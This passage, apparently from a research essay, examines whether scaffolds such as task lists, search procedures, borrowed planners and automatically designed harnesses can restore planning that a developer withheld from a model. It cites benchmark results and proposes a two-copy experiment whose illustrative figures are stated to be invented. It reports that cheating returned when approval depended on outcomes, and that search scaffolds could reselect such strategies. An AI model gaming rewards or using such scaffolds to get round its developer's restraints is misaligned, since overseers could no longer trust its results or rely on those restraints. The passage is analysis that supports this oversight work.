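How well a scaffold can substitute for planning depends on why the model plans poorly. A small model usually also knows less and makes more mistakes in each step, which may be why a task list closed only about a third of the gap between two Nemotron models on SWE-bench. A large model whose developer never trained it on long tasks could be far more reliable within each step, so a scaffold could help it more. MAKER shows that reliable steps can add up to a million correct moves when someone supplies the strategy.

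A developer might also train a model on long tasks and then try to remove its ability to plan. This could be difficult because even writing a short function involves choosing and ordering steps. Removing all of the ability might damage short-task skills, and removing only some of it might leave enough for a scaffold to use. A little further training might also restore what was removed. Results for small models can't settle whether these problems would occur.

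A model never trained on long tasks has still been trained on descriptions of them, because human text includes recipes, repair manuals, project schedules and accounts of plans that failed. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their goals as well as their skills, because people are agents. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about training on single steps, noting that models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs. A model without training on long tasks may mainly lack practice at revising a plan after a setback and deciding when to give it up.

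The source of the plan also matters. If the scaffold prompts the model for a plan and the plan is good, the model could already plan, so training did not fully hold that ability back. If a person writes the plan, holding planning back still achieves much of its purpose, because the agent follows a strategy that a person understands. A conventional planner can find plans that no person would, but only for problems that someone has described formally.

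If a model whose planning was held back in training can carry out the steps of a plan written by another model, the combined system can plan about as well as the model that wrote the plan. Holding planning back in one model therefore achieves little if its user can pay to use another developer's model for planning.

A search scaffold could also select the kind of strategy that MONA's training was meant not to reward. The training gives the model no credit for later results, but a scaffold such as LATS chooses actions by those results. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this combination, but cheating returned when they made approval depend on outcomes, which suggests that the risk is real.

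*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why restraining a model need not restrain the system around it. Its example is a search for a destination on a map of one-way connections between points. The model only has to look up whether one point connects directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about their neighbours until it finds the destination or runs out of points. For 1,000 points, this takes at most a million queries.

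If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model of fixed depth that answers in one go can't solve every case of a certain problem, even though a search procedure for it is known. A written chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size doesn't change this, but a much longer chain can. The proof shows that software can combine very simple answers into a result that the model couldn't produce alone. It concerns the hardest cases of one problem, so it doesn't imply that a scaffold can plan a software company.

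Gai and colleagues also trained models on records of scaffolded runs to see whether they could then do without the scaffold. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of problems alone and 43.6% with a scaffold that called it 85 times. After training on the records, it solved about 36% in a single reply, keeping roughly two fifths of the gain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way outperformed the scaffolded Qwen3-1.7B. Some supporters of readable agents had hoped to train a scaffold's gains back into the model, with approval for each step much as in MONA. These results suggest that a model of the same size may keep only part of those gains.

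### Scaffolds that models design for other models

Finding a good scaffold used to take a skilled engineer. In several 2026 studies, software found one, and that scaffold also helped models other than the one used in the search. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved a scaffold that the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then used. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. *MemoHarness* (2026) searches for a scaffold with GPT-5.3-Codex and applies it, unchanged, to six other models.

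| Study | Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoSaddler* | GAIA2, an agent benchmark | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | Average of four benchmarks | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 76.3% |
| *MemoHarness* | Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| *MemoHarness* | Terminal-Bench | GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| *MemoHarness* | Terminal-Bench | GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% |

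The GPT-5.4-mini figure is an average over 57 runs, all of which beat the baseline. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. One of these, BigToM, consists of short questions about what people believe, so the result is weak evidence about planning over a long task.

Terminal-Bench is closer to work that requires planning. GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.0% on it without the borrowed scaffold. With the scaffold, GLM-5 rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 72.2% that GPT-5.3-Codex scored without it, while GPT-4.1 gained only 3.8 points. A developer therefore can't safely use a model's starting score or another model's gain to predict how much a scaffold will help that model.

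A scaffold's gains don't always transfer, either. In the Haiku test, scaffolds from two rival search methods raised the average by only 1.4 and 0.2 points. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) found that scaffolds evolved for one programming language still helped with another in 18 of 20 pairings, but how much of the gain remained depended strongly on the new language. The paper attributes the gains to correcting recoverable execution mistakes, so these scaffolds may improve a model's execution without improving its plans.

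A strong model can design a scaffold once, and many users can then easily copy it to weaker models, so a developer who withholds planning can't count on a shortage of skilled scaffold builders. Automatic search also weakens the case for readable agents, because it selects a scaffold for its score, whether or not its messages are informative.

### An experiment with two versions of one model

In a direct test, the developer would train two copies of the same model, one on long tasks and the other on short tasks, with similar amounts of computation, until both did equally well on short tasks. Researchers would then run both on unfamiliar long tasks under the same series of scaffolds. Since the copies would share their size, general knowledge and short-task skill, the gap between them in a plain loop would come mainly from the long-task training.

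The measure would be the share of this gap that each scaffold closes for the restrained copy. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Scaffold | Restrained copy | Copy trained on long tasks | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Instruction to continue after an early stop | 26% | 60% | 15% |
| Task list written by the same copy | 30% | 61% | 25% |
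| Independent verifier | 38% | 66% | 45% |
| Plan written by a stronger model | 52% | 68% | 80% |

Results like these would suggest that a task list leaves most of the restraint in place, while a borrowed planner removes most of it. A large gain from the copy's own task list would suggest that it had already learned to plan from human text. If even a good plan from outside helped little, the copy would more likely be missing coherence or the ability to recover from mistakes. Testing the copy with the instruction to continue would show how much of the task list's benefit came from persistence.

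The series should also include memory aids, search, and a scaffold found automatically for the restrained copy, because a determined user would try them. Each scaffold would need the same token budget and several runs per task. Researchers would have to check for cheating, since its rate might differ between the two kinds of training. A third copy, trained on long tasks before the developer tried to remove its planning, would show whether removing the ability withstands scaffolding better than never training it.

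Several published comparisons share part of this design. METR compared the base version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI trained further, but the two differed in much more than practice at long tasks, and METR ran the base model only in its simplest scaffold. Farquhar and colleagues trained copies of one model with and without credit for later steps, but they used two-step tasks and didn't test whether a scaffold would make up the difference. Gai and colleagues used the closest method, but they studied how much of a scaffold's benefit a model could gain through training, while this experiment would measure how well a scaffold could replace that training.
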